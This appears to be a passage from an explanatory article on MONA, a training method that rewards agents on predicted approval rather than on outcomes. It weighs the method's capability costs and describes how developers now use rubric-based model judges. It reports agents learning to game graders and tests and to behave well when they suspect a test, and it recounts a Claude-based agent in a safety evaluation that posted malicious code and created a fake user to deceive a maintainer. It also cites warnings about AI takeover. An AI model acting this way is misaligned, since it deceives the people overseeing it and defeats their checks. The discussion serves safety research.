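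One reader of the blog post asked whether a well-behaved superhuman agent would also routinely enter situations that no human has experienced. If so, a cautious judge would reject many of the plans that make such an agent worth having. The post partly addresses this by pointing out that an agent can work at a speed and scale that people can't match, and can propose a new strategy and explain why it would work. But neither ability helps when a strategy works for reasons the judge can't follow.

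Another reader expected the agent to learn actions that merely look good to the judge. A commenter replied that tricking a person into approving the result of a weeks-long task is probably easier than tricking them into approving one step of it. This is a good argument for MONA when the alternative is a person rating the finished work, but a weaker one when the alternative is a reliable test.

### Would developers use a method that costs capability?

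Even a developer who accepts the safety argument has reasons not to act on it. Lower capability shows up immediately in benchmark scores and sales, while the benefit is avoiding a failure that nobody would have noticed in time. If customers then move to a competitor that trains on outcomes, the careful developer has lost business and the riskier agents are still in use. The pressure would also be greatest for the most capable agents, because they are worth the most money, and these are the agents for which MONA's designers expect the method to be needed.

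Small losses could compound if agents help to build their successors. Suppose foresight-only training makes each generation 5 percent less productive than it would otherwise have been, and these losses multiply. After ten generations, the agents would be about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) as productive as they could have been. A loss that looks tolerable in a single experiment might therefore be unacceptable to a company racing against other developers.

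One reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it could train capable agents. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, was reluctant to speculate in public about companies' decisions, but he wrote that no leading laboratory is anywhere near so competent that he couldn't suggest better ways to meet its own goals. The lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence that the method fails, though it may still reflect commercial pressure.

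A developer could limit the loss of capability by rewarding predicted outcomes only on selected tasks. An agent might learn mathematics from answer keys and programming from tests on an isolated computer, but learn to handle email and payments from approval based on predictions. Training different skills with different rewards is already normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with rewards suited to each domain, then combining them through distillation, in which one model learns to match others, instead of a final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. However, habits can spread from one skill to another. If the programming specialist has learned to exploit its tests, the combined model may do something similar with payments, even though no reward for handling payments encouraged it.

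Many tasks also have no outcome check, so using a judge for them sacrifices nothing. This argument is persuasive about the source of the reward, but it doesn't address the horizon. Even on a task with no answer key, an agent rewarded over a short horizon could lose good plans, as the invoice agent lost plan B.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to accept a lower reward, since customers don't want an agent that cheats. But a company would notice an advantage like the one MONA had in the write-tests-then-code experiment only if it had a second, more reliable check, and it would then be tempted to train on that check.

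Farquhar hopes that a coalition will support systems that are good enough instead of as capable as possible, provided people are confident they can still have the things they want. He calls this political solution a gamble.

A commenter on the blog post proposed a compromise in which a weaker, trusted model would make the decisions and learn from outcomes, while a stronger model advised it and was rewarded only when the weaker model approved the advice. Shah thought this would lose more capability than MONA, because only the weaker model could act, whereas MONA can train the most capable model available. Another commenter warned that a weaker model trained heavily on outcomes would learn to follow whatever advice earned the most reward, and that the stronger model would then learn to supply that advice, removing the protection.

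### What developers do now

Leading developers use outcome checks when they are available and model judges when they are not. DeepSeek describes simple rules and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with the model in training, which evaluates each attempt against a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek reports that this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs few human labels.

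An agent that judges itself needs monitoring, as the late collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment showed. Unlike their setup, DeepSeek's also trains the judge, which may help keep its judgments accurate.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a similar division. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on both verifiable rewards and its own critiques. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that the critiques compare pairs of responses using a rubric. They describe the judge for Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, as an agent that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They also note that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

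Zhipu AI's GLM-5 is another example. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists the model's criteria for conversation and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. No program can check these. The survey adds that companies often only partly document such practices, so it is hard to know how much of a model's training depends on them.

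Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge shows why developers still run code when they can. Before calibration, 87 percent of the mathematics answers it scored above 0.9 were right, compared with only 74 percent of the programs. The researchers explain that reading a program without running it doesn't reveal the unusual input that makes the program fail.

None of this is foresight-only training. DeepSeek's judge evaluates whole attempts, which for an agent can include the results of its earlier actions. Training then reinforces every step according to the overall score, so an early step is still rewarded for making a later one look better. MONA would prevent this. A developer who replaces an answer key with a judge but still rewards each step based on the whole attempt risks the agent exploiting the judge, without gaining MONA's protection.

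### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents 12 years earlier, gave a lecture series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men called training on human ratings a temporary fix. They said it gives AI systems an incentive to score highly without teaching them to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

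Human ratings are usually forecasts, and an agent can pursue a high score from a judge just as it can from a test, so the warning does not justify replacing outcomes with forecasts.

One of Christiano's examples resembles the behaviour that MONA is meant to discourage. In a safety evaluation, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The false user was useful only for what it might make the maintainer do later. With a one-step horizon, the agent gets no credit for that unless the judge approves of the deception. But we don't know from this example what in the agent's training led to this behaviour, so we can't conclude that a shorter horizon would have prevented it.

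Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This complicates estimates of the share of harmful strategies that checks miss. If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a developer who plants opportunities to cheat will conclude that the agent is safer than it is. It is also a problem for judges, since an agent that can work out what an evaluator wants is well placed to give a judge what the judge wants.

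Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. If training on foresight made a takeover less likely, the harm avoided would outweigh almost any loss of capability in the inequality, but no experiment has measured whether it would. Wells also reports that Christiano hopes governments will slow AI development sharply. Developers could then accept a less capable agent more easily, because their competitors would have to slow down too.
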